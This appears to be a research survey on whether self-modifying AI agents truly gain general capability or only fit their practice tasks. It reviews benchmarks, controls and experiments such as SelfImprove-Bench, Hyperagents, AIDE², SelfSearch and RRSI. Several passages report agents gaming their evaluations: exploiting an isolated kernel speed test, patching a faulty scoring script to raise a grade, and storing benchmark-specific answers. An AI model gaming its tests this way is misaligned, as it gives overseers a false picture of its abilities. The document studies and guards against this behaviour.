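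An agent can adapt to one kind of change and fail at the other. This happens with the successor representation, a method that stores where the agent usually ends up. *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* defines it by a table M. For rewards that depend only on the place,

M(s, s′) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ × (1 if the agent is at s′ at step t, otherwise 0) ], starting from s

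V(s) = Σ M(s, s′) × R(s′), summed over all places s′

M is the expected number of future visits to s′, starting from s, under the agent's usual policy. The factor γ, between 0 and 1, gives later visits less weight. R is the reward at each place, and V is the value of being at s.

Suppose an agent chooses between two doors. Door 1 leads to hall 1 and then room A, which holds a reward of 10. Door 2 leads to hall 2 and then room B, which holds a reward of 2. Each room is two steps from its door, so with γ = 0.9 the agent stores an entry of 0.81 for each. Multiplying these entries by the rewards gives a value of 8.1 for door 1 and 1.62 for door 2.

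Now the tester swaps the rewards and lets the agent look inside both rooms. The agent multiplies the same entries by the new rewards, finds that door 2 is worth 8.1, and switches doors. In another test, the tester swaps the passages instead of the rewards, so that hall 1 leads to room B. The agent starts in each hall and sees where that hall now leads. This corrects its entries for the halls, but its entry for door 1 still predicts room A, so it keeps choosing door 1 until it has walked the whole way from a door to a room.

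| What the agent stores | After the rewards swap | After the passages swap |
|---|---|---|
| The value of each door | Wrong door | Wrong door |
| The rooms each door leads to (successor representation) | Right door | Wrong door |
| Where every single step leads | Right door | Right door |

An agent that stores individual steps needs more computation because it must work out the consequences each time it chooses. *Predictive representations* (2024) describes a trade-off in which a predictive cache answers some queries with little computation but cannot answer others accurately. People seem to use a mixture of the two approaches. They adjust better to changed rewards than to changed passages, though they can adjust to both.

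A self-modifying agent could have the same partial flexibility. Suppose it has stored which script in a company's repository produces which report. It will handle a request for a different report, but it will run the wrong script after someone reorganizes them. A tester who varied only the requests would wrongly conclude that the agent understood the repository.

### Adaptation as the mark of an agent

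Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) build this kind of test into their definition of an agent in *Discovering Agents*. Under their definition, which is stricter than the usual one, an agent is a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. A rock that happens to fit a pipe perfectly blocks water as well as a designed plug, but it is not an agent because it would not change shape for a wider pipe.

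Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. The floor is icy, so the mouse moves in the direction it chooses with probability 0.75 and slips the other way otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. Going right gets the cheese with probability

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

and going left with probability 0.30. If the cheese moves to the left nine times in ten, the mouse should go left. It should also go left if the cheese stays put but the ice gets so bad that it slips three times in four. A mouse that had stored "go right" would be wrong in both cases.

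The mouse has to know about the change, for example from repeated trials. Even a perfect planner will walk into a new wall if its map is old. Kenton and colleagues distinguish changes that happen before a system settles on its policy from changes that happen afterwards, when it cannot respond. If a tester changes the environment and gives the agent no way to find out, the test measures what information the agent has, and failure is little evidence of whether it plans or recalls.

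The result also depends on what counts as part of the system. A thermostat alone does not qualify as an agent, because if someone rewires the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat will still switch it on when the room is cold. But its designers would have built it differently had they known, so the thermostat together with the process that created it does qualify. Kenton and colleagues similarly classify the training process of most reinforcement learning systems as an agent, but generally not the frozen policy it produces.

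The tester of a self-modifying agent has to decide whether the improver is part of the system under test. A successor that has only a route table cannot adapt to a moved exit, but the whole system can, given another night to modify itself. Both results are useful because the frozen successor's score shows what it can do without further modification, and the whole system's recovery time shows how much of its flexibility depends on that modification. Freezing the weights does not always remove flexibility, because meta-trained networks can learn a new task in working memory.

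### What competence at many goals implies

An agent that can reach any exit in a familiar maze must have stored more than one route. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, turned this intuition into a theorem. They assume an environment with finitely many states and at least two actions, where every state is reachable from every other, the rules never change and the agent sees everything. A goal is a sequence of up to n sub-goals, such as reaching one place and then another, or a choice between such sequences. The agent's actions are not random, and for every goal ψ of this kind,

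P(agent achieves ψ) ≥ (1 − δ) × P(best possible agent achieves ψ)

Let P be the true probability that a given action in a given state leads to some next state. Then anyone who can observe which actions the agent chooses for different goals can calculate an estimate P̂ with

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

To make the calculation, the tester offers the agent either-or goals. On an icy floor, for instance, the agent could choose between slipping at most k times in n steps and slipping more than k times. A competent agent picks whichever is more likely, and the value of k at which its choice flips shows how slippery the floor is.

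Suppose a step goes as intended with probability 0.75 and the agent succeeds at least 90% as often as the best possible agent. The estimate of that probability recovered from the agent is within about 0.09 of the true value if the agent handles goals of up to 51 sub-goals, and within 0.03 if it handles up to 501. An agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best possible one contains an equally accurate model if it can handle goals about nine times as long. Richens and colleagues prove that nothing can be recovered from agents that are competent only at goals they must achieve with their next action.

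They also tried the method on agents trained in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, but the recovered model was still accurate on average and improved as the agents mastered longer goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to agents that see only part of their environment and to agents that act partly at random, although the estimate is less accurate for the latter.

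The theorem rules out memorization in the sense of storing only a few routes, because the choices of an agent this competent contain enough information to simulate its environment. But that information may describe only one environment. Richens and colleagues study new goals, not new environments, so an agent that knows one maze perfectly can satisfy every condition of the theorem and still fail in the next maze.

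Richens and colleagues combine their theorem with an earlier one by Richens and Everitt to show that adapting to changed environments requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in a fixed one. Suppose a light comes on in the maze at exactly the moment a door opens. To pursue goals in that maze, the agent needs to know only that the two go together. Once someone disconnects them, the agent also needs to know whether the light was opening the door or the door was switching on the light.

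The theorem also does not specify how the agent stores its model or whether it uses the model to plan. A table with an action for every situation and goal would satisfy the conditions. Nobody will build that table in full, since even 20 states allow about 10^13 sequences of ten places to visit, but the proof needs competence at only n simple goals, which a table can easily cover. A tester who always asks for the same few goals could therefore extract an accurate model from a list of stored answers.

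### SelfImprove-Bench and its five levels

SelfImprove-Bench applies graded changes to agents built on language models. Xu and colleagues use six games, paired by the main ability they require. Farm (growing crops for profit) and Combat (card battles) require planning. Sweepmine (locating mines from numbers) and Hero (inferring hidden rules from demonstrations) require reasoning. MC (collecting resources in a Minecraft world) and Astray (steering a ball through a maze) require exploration.

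The three methods of self-modification tested all leave the model's weights unchanged. ACE keeps a playbook of written advice. AHE revises the prompt, tools and control code. HyperAgents uses an improver that can edit the agent's whole code repository. Each method was tested on six games, for 18 combinations in total. The table shows how often the score rose at each level. For G4, it covers HyperAgents in eight pairings of a practice game with a test game.

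| Level | What the agent faces | Scores that rose |
|---|---|---|
| G0 | A task it has practised on | 10 of 18 |
| G1 | New instances of the same difficulty | 16 of 18 |
| G2 | Harder instances | 14 of 18 |
| G3 | The other game in the pair | 9 of 18 |
| G4 | A game that requires a different ability | 5 of 8 |

To compare gains across games, Xu and colleagues use the headroom-closed index, which Duan and colleagues introduced. It is the share of the possible improvement that the agent achieved:

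index = (score after − score before) ÷ (reference score − score before)

On new Sweepmine boards, for example, ACE raised its score from 0.134 to 0.316 out of a possible 1. The index is the gain of 0.182 divided by the 0.866 that was available, or 21%. The same gain from a starting score of 0.6 would give 46%, because only 0.4 would have been available.

The index becomes unstable when the starting score leaves little room for improvement. AHE's replay score on MC fell from 0.903 to 0.728, which gives an index of about −180%. On the harder MC tasks, AHE started at a perfect 1.000, so the index is undefined and the score could only fall. The score that counts as 100% need not be a perfect score. For new Farm instances, the published figures imply that it is the score HyperAgents reached after practising on Farm, which is how HyperAgents could score 109% on Farm after practising only on Combat.

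### What the levels revealed

Scores fell in eight of 18 replay comparisons and rose in 16 of 18 comparisons on new instances. If the gains came only from memorized answers, they would be largest on replayed tasks and absent on new ones. Stored answers to particular tasks therefore cannot explain most of the gains.

The drops on replay are weaker evidence that the agents forgot what they had learned. The baseline for replay is the agent just before it first encountered the task, when it had often already learned from earlier tasks. The comparison on new instances uses the original agent as its baseline, which leaves more room for improvement.

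Practice on one game helped with the other in only one direction. All three methods did better at Sweepmine after practising on Hero, with gains of 0.10 to 0.18. All three did worse at Hero after practising on Sweepmine, but by at most 0.03, which could be noise. Practising on Hero did not improve HyperAgents on new Hero tasks, but it improved HyperAgents at Sweepmine more than practising on Sweepmine did.

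Combat shows most clearly what the agents stored. All three methods detected that the agent was sacrificing health to win battles quickly. ACE added written advice to compare plans by remaining health, while AHE and HyperAgents each wrote a program that searches for the plan that preserves the most health. Scores can exceed 1 because they are relative to a search program that does not always find the best plan.

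| Method | What it stored about health | New battles | Harder battles |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | Advice | 0.53 → 0.59 | 0.23 → 0.39 |
| AHE | A solver | 0.67 → 1.43 | 0.30 → 1.20 |
| HyperAgents | A solver | 0.60 → 1.43 | 0.23 → 1.31 |

The methods differ in other ways, but the solver is the most likely reason for the gap. Like the maze agent's better planner, the solver is a stored method that computes a new answer for every battle.

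Xu and colleagues also had HyperAgents practise on a single fixed instance of a game instead of random instances of the same difficulty. On Combat, practice on the fixed instance led to scores of 0.77 on new battles and 0.51 on harder ones, compared with 1.43 and 1.31 after varied practice. Measured from the original agent's scores, practice on one battle produced roughly a fifth to a quarter of the gain from varied practice, so some of what the agent learned from that battle was general, but most of the gain required variety.

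The comparison on Hero was inconclusive. The fixed instance led to a slightly higher score on new tasks (0.100 against 0.085) and a lower one on harder tasks (0.017 against 0.082), but all four scores are close to zero. The published scores have no error bars, and the tests for MC and Astray use only five tasks per game, so one task can move a score by up to 0.2. The gains on Combat are large enough to be convincing anyway, but many of the other differences are too small.

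### Controls that a claim of capability gain needs

A successor can score higher because it makes more attempts or reads more text before answering, so its predecessor must get the same resources. In *Beyond Final Scores* (2026), a model extracts lessons from a completed task, then attempts a new task once with the lessons and once without them. Both attempts use the same harness, working environment and resource limits, and separate workspaces prevent files from the old task from carrying over. *Discovery Foundation Models* (2026) also requires controls for prompts written for one benchmark and for memories that nearly duplicate the test task. Near-duplicates are hard to exclude. SelfImprove-Bench, for example, rejects repeated task descriptions, but two different descriptions can still produce the same game.

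Even when agents have equal resources, a memory may help for reasons other than its content. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) tested this on four energy-system tasks by giving agents memory cards that matched the task, shuffled cards, or no cards. For Anthropic's Sonnet, matching cards raised the final result by 14.7 points over no memory, and shuffled cards raised it by 14.9. For GPT-5.4, the gains were 5.0 and 4.8. Without the shuffled cards as a control, the gains from matching cards would have looked like lessons carried from one task to the next.

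The whole process of self-modification also needs repeating, because testing one finished successor many times shows only how reliably that successor works. *Self-Improvement Memory Enables Continual Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) distinguishes such tests from independent runs of the process, which show how reliably it produces good successors. In *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) ran two memory methods three times each on web browser tasks. On 180 tasks involving the site GitLab, the best and worst runs of an agent with no memory differed by 4.4 percentage points. With ReasoningBank, a method that stores written lessons, they differed by 7.8 points. Memory increased the variation in 17 of 24 comparisons. Early luck affects what the agent stores, which affects its later tasks. A five-point gain in a single run could therefore be entirely luck.

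Changing the underlying model can also change the verdict. Earlier work had reported that ReasoningBank raised success on a set of web tasks from 46.7% to 53.9%. Ye and colleagues' newer model achieved 55.3% on that set without memory. Adding ReasoningBank to it raised success on the full benchmark by only 1.5 points, a difference that chance could explain. The stored lessons may have supplied something the older model lacked. If so, the gain was real for that model but not lasting. *MemRSI* (2026) includes a complementary check of whether a learned way of managing memory still works with other answering agents and model families.

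Finally, someone should read what the agent stored. Ye and colleagues found memories containing advice to use APIs, although the agent could only use a browser. A score would have revealed a problem but not its cause.

Reading an agent's changes also has limits as a test of whether they are general. Xu and colleagues had a language model label 915 changes that the agents kept. It classified only 14% of ACE's changes, 8% of AHE's and 37% of HyperAgents' as applying beyond the game at hand, yet practice on one game sometimes improved results on others. A change that looks specific to one game can be useful elsewhere. If the agent changes its weights, there may be nothing readable to inspect.

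### Why neither transfer nor its absence is conclusive

An agent can pass every new task without a general method if the new tasks share a regularity with the old ones, such as exits that are always in the east wall. The underlying model may also have been exposed to the test problems before self-modification began, as the Qwen models apparently had been. A trivial repair, such as correcting the format of the agent's answers, can also raise scores on unrelated tasks. That gain persists, so it counts as a capability gain, but it comes from removing an obstacle and isn't evidence of better reasoning or planning.

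An agent can also have a general method and fail to show it. AHE had no room to improve on the harder MC tasks. HyperAgents' practice on Hero seemed to have no value until someone tested it on Sweepmine. A better planner doesn't help in mazes where the agent's difficulty is reading the map. A successor that checks its route table first may follow an outdated route without calling its good planner.

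The same problem arises with animals. A rat that keeps pressing a lever after its food reward has been devalued (made unpleasant) may have a habit, or it may not have learned that the food has changed. Turner and Balleine (2023), in *Stimulus control of habits*, therefore looked for positive evidence of a stored response. They trained rats to make a different response to each of two signals, with the same food as the reward for both. Devaluing the food did not reduce the rats' responding, and each signal still produced its own response. A failure to learn that the food had changed would not explain why the rats still responded differently to the two signals.

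The equivalent test for the maze agent is to move the exit and see how the agent fails. If it runs out of time halfway through a search, its planner is too slow for the new problem. If it walks straight to the blank wall where the exit used to be, it is replaying a stored route. Deleting the table and rerunning the test is less informative than one might expect, because deleting a better planner would also remove the gain.

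## What experiments on self-improving agents have found

Researchers have tested several self-modifying agents on tasks and benchmarks that the improver never used. In some experiments, almost all of the gain disappeared on the new tasks, while in others it was larger there than on the practised ones. A few experiments also moved the improver to a new field to test whether it had become better at producing successors.

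### Testing the improver in a new field

The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) is a system of coding agents that rewrite their own code. It began with one simple agent that had only a command line and a file editor, according to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026). Ren and colleagues explain that the system keeps the resulting versions in an archive, so it can follow several lines of descent at once instead of always modifying the latest version.

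In *Hyperagents*, Zhang and colleagues tested whether the DGM had learned anything general about improving agents. They froze the improver and gave it 50 iterations to produce an agent that could grade solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. With the original improver, the best agents had a median score of 0 over five runs. Starting from agents that the DGM had evolved in other fields made almost no difference. Hyperagents, which can also edit their own improvement procedure, started with a median of 0 too, but they produced substantially better graders after evolving in other fields.

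Because the improver could not change during the test, the hyperagents must have brought something useful with them. The DGM probably failed because its handwritten procedure for deciding what to change stayed fixed, so practice could improve its coding but not its choice of changes. The zeros leave some doubt, because an improver that had learned a little, but not enough to build one working grader in 50 iterations, would also have scored 0.

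The Huxley-Gödel Machine (2025) addresses a related problem within a single search. Its developers found that an agent's benchmark score is a poor guide to its potential for further self-improvement. According to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement*, they rate each agent by its clade (the agent and all its descendants), combining the descendants' results into one measure.

Suppose agent A solves 50 of 100 tasks and agent B solves 45, but A's descendants average 48 and B's average 60. A search that ranks agents by their own scores will keep modifying A, while one that ranks them by their descendants' average score will switch to B. The maze agent with its route table is an extreme case of A, since it scores 100 on the old mazes but gives its successor nothing to build on.

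The developers also proved that, under certain assumptions, a system that knew the true value of this measure could simulate a Gödel machine. In practice, a system has to estimate the value from the descendants it has already produced and tested. If those tests reuse the same tasks, a lineage that stores more answers in every generation will also look productive.

### Hidden scores and outside benchmarks

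Srikanth and colleagues used two sets of scores to keep their research agent, AIDE², from fitting its tests. While the inner agent works on a task, such as training a model, it sees only a public score. It then submits one solution, x̂, which the system scores on private data. The agent's grade is the average over all T tasks:

g(a) = (1/T) Σₜ private score of x̂ₜ

An inner agent that tunes its solutions too closely to the public data will therefore get a poor grade. The outer agent, which rewrites the inner one, does see the grades, and the system keeps a rewrite only if it earns the best grade so far.

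The grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778 over the seven accepted rewrites, compared with 0.749 for a production agent that the company's engineers had developed over two years. In two further runs, the system accepted two and four rewrites. Keeping the data private prevents only the inner agent from fitting to them. The system still picked the best of about 100 versions by this grade, so luck could explain part of the rise.

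The four outside benchmarks are better evidence because they played no part in the selection. They were 10 programming-contest problems, 22 machine-learning competitions, 18 research codebases and one weather-forecasting task. The final agent matched or beat the production agent on all four, although the step-47 version did better than the final one on the competitions and the weather task. In all three runs of the weather task, both evolved versions found the same family of changes to the forecasting model's numerical core, while the starting version and the production agent each found a comparable solution at most once. This result is impressive in an unfamiliar field, but it comes from a single task.

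The final agent's code helps explain the transfer. The starting version always worked on its highest-scoring solution. The final version divides its effort among five general strategies, such as rewriting aggressively or keeping things simple, and favours those that have done well. Every five steps it also tries a different strategy on the best solution so far. Its prompts contain a short summary instead of the full history. This made them 7 to about 50 times shorter on the outside benchmarks and left room for more attempts within the same budget.

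Not every change was general or useful. One patched a particular task's faulty scoring script, which crashed on all of its test cases whenever one failed. The patch could raise the grade on that task but not on the outside benchmarks. Another, a penalty meant to guard against lucky scores, never affected which solution the agent submitted.

Srikanth and colleagues also tested whether the agents' solutions worked outside the test the agents could see. Each agent wrote kernels, small programs for graphics chips, and saw only how fast each kernel ran by itself. The researchers then put the kernels into complete training programs and measured how much of the speed-up remained. By this measure, the starting version of the agent had exploited the isolated test in 55% of 38 cases, the version from step 47 in 39% and the final version in 32%. The grade did not directly reward this decline, and the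 researchers could not tell which rewrites had caused it.

The ignition test examined whether an improved agent is also better at making improvements. All six runs started from the version produced at step 47 and lasted 50 steps. That evolved version did the rewriting in three runs, and the production agent did it in the other three. The average final grades were 0.780 with the evolved agent and 0.782 with the production agent. Runs with the evolved agent reached their final range after about 20 steps, compared with about 40 for the others. That difference would matter a great deal if it were reliable, but the runs varied too much for three on each side to establish it. The comparison is also demanding, because the evolved agent is measured against a production agent with two years of engineering behind it instead of against its own starting version.

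### Improvement without practice tasks

In *SelfSearch*, Yang, Kong and Jo (2026) ruled out fitting to practice tasks by giving their agent no benchmark tasks or scores during the search. The agent, which they adapted from the DGM's published code, reads records of earlier attempts at self-modification and then edits its own code. For example, if it has trouble reading a long record, it may build a tool for reading long files.

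The researchers ran two lineages for ten generations. They told one to look for missing abilities and the other to get better at changing its approach when something fails. They then tested the last agent in each lineage on three programming benchmarks, using models from two families. Of the 12 scores, ten were higher than the starting agent's, one was equal and one was lower. The largest gain was on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 tasks that an agent carries out on a command line. The starting agent succeeded on 43.8% of the tasks, and the last agent in one lineage succeeded on 55.1%. The last agent in the other lineage from the same search reached 44.9%.

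Extra computation cannot explain the larger gain, because the cost per task rose by only 3%. Most of the changes added basic tools, such as one for replacing an exact piece of text and one for viewing a range of lines, so an agent that already had such tools would have had less to gain. With more generous limits, one of the evolved agents solved 82% of the Terminal-Bench tasks, tying the best of nine publicly compared harnesses.

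SelfSearch also provides some evidence about the improver. In one variation, the original agent made all the edits, but each generation still inherited the edited code. In another, successors made the edits but could not read the earlier records. The table shows the average success of the two final agents on 120 software repairs.

| Version | GPT models | DeepSeek models |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 75.0% | 81.7% |
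| Original agent makes every edit | 74.6% | 83.8% |
| No access to earlier records | 74.2% | 83.8% |
| Full SelfSearch | 76.2% | 86.7% |

The full version did best with both families, as one would expect if successors become better improvers. However, it beat the version with a fixed improver by only two to four tasks.

### Restricting what the improver may keep

Most improvers do have practice tasks, and Xia, Han and colleagues (2026), in *RRSI*, measured how much this matters. They let several methods modify the same harness around Claude Opus 4.8, using 120 legal tasks from the Harvey LAB benchmark. They then tested the modified harnesses on 40 new tasks from that benchmark and on three other benchmarks of professional work. Their own method, also called RRSI, restricts both the changes the improver may propose and those it may keep.

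| Method | Practice tasks | New tasks, same benchmark | Three other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting harness | 89.4 | 86.9 | 39.7 |
| Meta-Harness | 93.0 | 89.2 | 40.6 |
| HarnessX | 91.8 | 89.1 | 39.7 |
| TTHE | 91.1 | 88.5 | 38.0 |
| AHE | 90.7 | 88.7 | 39.2 |
| RRSI with no restrictions | 92.8 | 88.9 | 40.3 |
| RRSI without restrictions on proposals | 90.7 | 88.8 | 41.9 |
| RRSI without restrictions on acceptance | 91.5 | 88.7 | 41.0 |
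| RRSI | 90.5 | 89.2 | 43.6 |

Unrestricted evolution gained 3.4 points on the practice tasks but only 0.6 on the other benchmarks. Full RRSI gained 1.1 points on the practice tasks and 3.9 on the others. The harness started at 89.4 on the practice tasks, which left little room to improve there and helps explain why RRSI gained more on the other benchmarks.

This difference did not appear on the 40 new legal tasks, where every method gained between 1.6 and 2.3 points and Meta-Harness did exactly as well as RRSI. A developer who held out tasks only from the practice benchmark would have concluded that the two methods generalized equally well.

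The restrictions on proposals begin with an edit budget. In round t of T, a candidate may contain at most

bₜ = b_min + (b_max − b_min) × ½(1 + cos(πt/T))

separate edits, rounded to a whole number. In the legal experiment, the limit falls from three edits at the start to two halfway through the 20 rounds and one at the end. A candidate with many edits can fit more peculiarities of the practice tasks, and its score does not reveal which edit helped. The improver also receives a history of what it has tried, so it need not keep testing rejected ideas on the same tasks. When progress stalls, it has to spend part of its effort on components it has not yet changed.

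Next, another model screens the proposed code for leakage and rejects any that contains task names, stored answers or logic specific to the practice benchmark. This happens before the candidate runs because a high score might otherwise lead the improver to try more edits of the same kind.

A candidate that passes the screen must also clear a noise floor. The researchers first test the unchanged harness repeatedly to see how much its score varies by chance, and call this amount δ. RRSI can accept a candidate only if

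new score ≥ best score so far − δ

This prevents small declines, each of which could pass for noise, from adding up. RRSI also limits how many more tokens (the units of text a model processes) a candidate can use for a given gain. In the coding experiment, δ was three successes in 178 attempts. A candidate with a gain above δ could use 10% more tokens, plus 25% for each success gained. One candidate gained seven successes, which allowed it 185% more tokens, and RRSI accepted it because it used only 130% more. Another used just 26% more, but RRSI rejected it because its gain of three successes did not exceed δ.

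The last restriction is pruning. If no edit to a component has raised the score for several rounds, RRSI instructs the improver to remove what it added there.

The final harnesses show what these rules excluded. Meta-Harness had accumulated a 730-word working method that restated how the legal benchmark grades answers. TTHE had added about 8,500 words of instructions, and roughly 1,000 of them applied only to marked-up versions of legal documents, though the agent had to read them on other benchmarks too. Neither harness contained a task name, so a search for leaked names would have found nothing. RRSI accepted four of 32 candidate edits. All four make the agent check its work before finishing, for example by rereading the file it has written and looking for missing source values.

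RRSI also transferred in two other fields. After practice on Terminal-Bench, the harness improved from 82.0% to 83.8% on SWE-bench Verified, which tests repairs to real software. After practice on engineering designs, it improved from 17.7 to 22.0 on a separate engineering benchmark, which is graded by simulators, so good writing cannot raise the score. A second run of the legal experiment reached 43.7 on the three other benchmarks, almost the same as the first run.

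RRSI still gained more in practice than in transfer. With Gemini 3.5 Flash, it gained 14.1 points on Terminal-Bench but 2.2 on the software repairs. It also used 2.42 million tokens per legal task, compared with 1.56 million for the starting harness, and Xia and colleagues accept that the extra computation produced part of the gain. Computation alone cannot explain RRSI's lead over unrestricted evolution, which used 3.80 million tokens and transferred less. But the starting harness was not tested with as many tokens as RRSI used, so it is unclear how much of the 3.9 points came from better design.

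### Fitting, extra computation and reusable mechanisms

*Harness-Delta Attribution* (2026) provides a way to separate these causes. Let S(H₀) be the score of the starting harness, S(Ĥ) the score of the evolved one, and S(H₀ scaled) the score of the starting harness with as much computation as the evolved one uses. Then

S(Ĥ) − S(H₀) = [S(H₀ scaled) − S(H₀)] + [S(Ĥ) − S(H₀ scaled)]

The first bracket is the gain from extra computation, and the second is what the new harness adds. That addition can still combine the effects of edits that install a reusable mechanism and edits that only fit the practice tasks. Xia and colleagues credit an August 2026 blog post by Ding and colleagues, *What evolves when we talk about harness evolution?*, with separating the two kinds of edits.

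Suppose the original maze planner solves 70 old mazes in ten seconds each, and an evolved successor solves 90 in twenty seconds each. With twenty seconds per maze, the original would have solved 84, so 14 of the 20 additional mazes come from extra time and six from the successor's design. On 100 new mazes, with twenty seconds each, the original solves 84 and the successor 86. About two of the six points are therefore a reusable improvement, and the other four are task fitting.

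In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) made such a comparison. They evolved a harness on Terminal-Bench 2.1 with AHE, one of the methods in the table above, and compared this with simpler ways to use a budget of five attempts per task. They averaged the results over three models. The agents had to judge their own work in one condition and could see whether an attempt passed the task's tests in the other.

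| Method | Without test results | With test results |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt with the starting harness | 68.2% | 67.6% |
| Five independent attempts | 72.3% | 82.0% |
| Five successive revisions of the answer | 69.3% | 76.9% |
| One harness evolved for all tasks | 67.4% | 69.7% |
| A harness evolved separately for each task | 71.8% | 75.5% |

The evolved harness for all tasks came last among the methods with the larger budget in both conditions. The second column favours the five independent attempts, because the researchers counted a task as solved if any of the five passed, and did this only for that method. When they scored every method that way, harness evolution reached 79.0%, still behind independent attempts at 82.0% and successive revisions at 87.1%.

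Repeated attempts at one task don't help with the next, though, whereas a better harness would. Wang and colleagues therefore also evolved a harness on 45 tasks, chose the version that did best on ten others, and tested it on the remaining 34. The average was 63.2% both before and after. With only 34 tasks and two runs per model, this result cannot rule out a gain of a few points.

*Agentic Harness Engineering* (2026), by the method's developers, had reported strong generalization across tasks and models. One difference between the studies is that Wang and colleagues switched off a component that looks for existing harnesses tuned to the benchmark. They wanted to measure what the agent learned from its own feedback, and finding someone else's solution would have obscured that.

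The same researchers got very different results in games, where the agent evolved a separate harness for each game as it played. On the 25 public games of ARC-AGI-3, the average score with Claude Opus 4.8 was 43.3 with a fixed harness, 59.3 when the agent could change its memory, and 77.5 when it could also write skills and tools. With GPT-5.6 Terra, the corresponding scores were 21.1, 25.9 and 38.2. The tools included one for comparing successive frames and one for marking routes. All versions had the same limit of 2,000 actions, so the higher scores did not come simply from playing longer. But the researchers did not try to find a harness that worked in other games, so these scores are evidence of useful adaptation to one environment at a time.

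Other harness experiments have found gains on held-out tasks. *Raven* (2026) reports that a method called HarnessBank improved success on tasks withheld from evolution in all seven benchmarks, with the same 27-billion-parameter model throughout. Six of the seven gains met the method's own standard for a reliable difference. The gain on the seventh benchmark, which had only 26 test tasks, did not. The useful edits dealt with general failures, such as running out of room to reason or finishing too early. However, the test tasks came from the same benchmarks as the practice tasks, and in the RRSI experiment the differences between methods appeared only on other benchmarks.

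### Lessons that harm similar tasks

An agent that stores written lessons can apply them to tasks they do not fit, even if it sees each task only once. Ye and colleagues found that memory made web agents' results vary more between runs, and they also tested whether task order matters.

The standard order of WebArena, a benchmark of 812 web browsing tasks, puts the easy tasks first, which gives a learning agent an accidental curriculum. An agent without memory solves about 75% of the early tasks and fewer than 40% of those after roughly the 150th. ReasoningBank raised success by 1.5 points in that order but lowered it by 4.5 points when the researchers shuffled the tasks. Agent Workflow Memory, which stores step-by-step procedures from successful attempts, fell from 54.1% in the standard order to 49.1% in one of the shuffled orders, while an agent with no memory scored 54.8%.

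Vague instructions seem to be part of the cause. For instance, the unusable advice about APIs came from a model that hadn't been told the agent had only a browser. Clearer descriptions of the environment, along with feedback and grading criteria, recovered 31% of the loss in shuffled task orders. The rest is unexplained, possibly because an agent that starts with hard tasks stores more bad lessons early and then consults them for longer.

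In *When Should Agents Remember?*, Tang, Gao and colleagues (2026) added one lesson at a time to an agent's memory. They then tested the agent on tasks where the lesson should help, tasks that looked similar but did not call for it, and tasks the agent could already solve. Many lessons improved performance on the tasks where they should help but reduced it on the similar-looking ones. Broad lessons did more harm than specific ones.

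The maze agent could make the same mistake. Suppose it learns in one maze that keeping a hand on the left wall leads to the exit. This works in every maze whose walls are all connected, but in a maze with a free-standing block of walls, an agent that starts beside the block may circle it forever. The lesson is safe to reuse if the agent also stores the condition that all the walls must be connected.

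Tang and colleagues therefore require each lesson to state when it applies, what the agent should do differently, what should happen as a result and how to check it. The system then tries the lesson temporarily and stores it only if it passes three tests:

average gain where it should help ≥ 3 points

failure rate on cases designed to expose overuse ≤ 5%

average loss on tasks already solved ≤ 1 point

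By default, the system uses 8 cases for the first test and 16 for each of the others. If a lesson helps but fails in a recognizable kind of case, the system may narrow the lesson's condition once and test it again.

In one run, the system stored 104 of 380 candidate lessons. Of the rejected lessons, 101 had a large enough gain to pass the first test but failed an average of 22.8% of the cases designed to expose overuse. An agent that judged lessons only by whether they helped on related tasks would have kept all 101. The stored lessons failed an average of 1.3% of the overuse cases, but this understates their failure rate because the same cases were used to decide which lessons to keep.

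Leaving out the overuse test raised the share of stored lessons that were harmful from 3.6% to 10.6%, while success on WebArena fell less, from 39.8% to 37.4%. The test's 16 cases are too few to catch every bad lesson. A lesson has to pass all 16, because one failure would exceed the 5% limit, but a lesson that misfires on one similar task in ten will still pass all 16 about 19% of the time.

The comparison with other methods is less clear, because many used different underlying models. With the same model, DeepSeek-V3.1, the gated agent solved 39.8% of WebArena tasks, while ACE, which keeps a written playbook, solved 26.4%. But Ye and colleagues' agent solved 54.8% with GPT-5-mini and no memory, so the gate, like ReasoningBank, may help a stronger agent less.

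### Why some loops transferred and others did not

The same method of evolution can produce different results in different experiments. AHE gained nothing on the 34 held-out Terminal-Bench tasks. In the legal experiment, it gained 1.8 points on new tasks from the same benchmark and lost about half a point on the other three benchmarks. But in the card battles of SelfImprove-Bench, where it wrote a solver, it more than doubled its score on new battles.

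What the improver stored in a harness is a better guide to whether it will transfer. The harnesses that transferred contained search strategies, file tools, checks on finished work and remedies for common failures. Those that did not transfer described one benchmark's grading or one type of document. This pattern comes from reading the harnesses after the results were known, which makes it easy to find a flattering explanation for the ones that transferred. The evidence would be more convincing if someone predicted from the text of each edit whether it would transfer and then tested the prediction.

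The successful loops also made it harder to improve by exploiting details of the practice tasks. AIDE² had to improve on three families of tasks at once, SelfSearch had no practice tasks, and RRSI screened its edits. Since these systems differed in many other respects, comparing them cannot show whether this caused their success. RRSI's comparisons of variants of its loop are stronger evidence, because they kept the model, practice tasks and number of candidates the same. Removing either group of restrictions raised the practice score and lowered the score on other benchmarks.

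Gains also depend on how much room there is for improvement. Wang and colleagues suggest that scores on Terminal-Bench may depend little on the harness, because a capable model with a command line can already solve most of the tasks within its reach. That may be true of the models they used, but it cannot be true of the benchmark in general, since SelfSearch gained up to 11 points on it. *Beneath the Surface*, by a different Wang and colleagues, also found that gains from harness evolution transfer inconsistently.

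There is much less evidence that the ability to improve carries over. The ignition test ended in a near tie, and SelfSearch beat a fixed improver by a few tasks. The clearest positive result is the hyperagents' success at building mathematics graders, but that is only one new field, and the untrained improver hardly scored at all in it.

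## Consequences for containing self-improvement and measuring its risk

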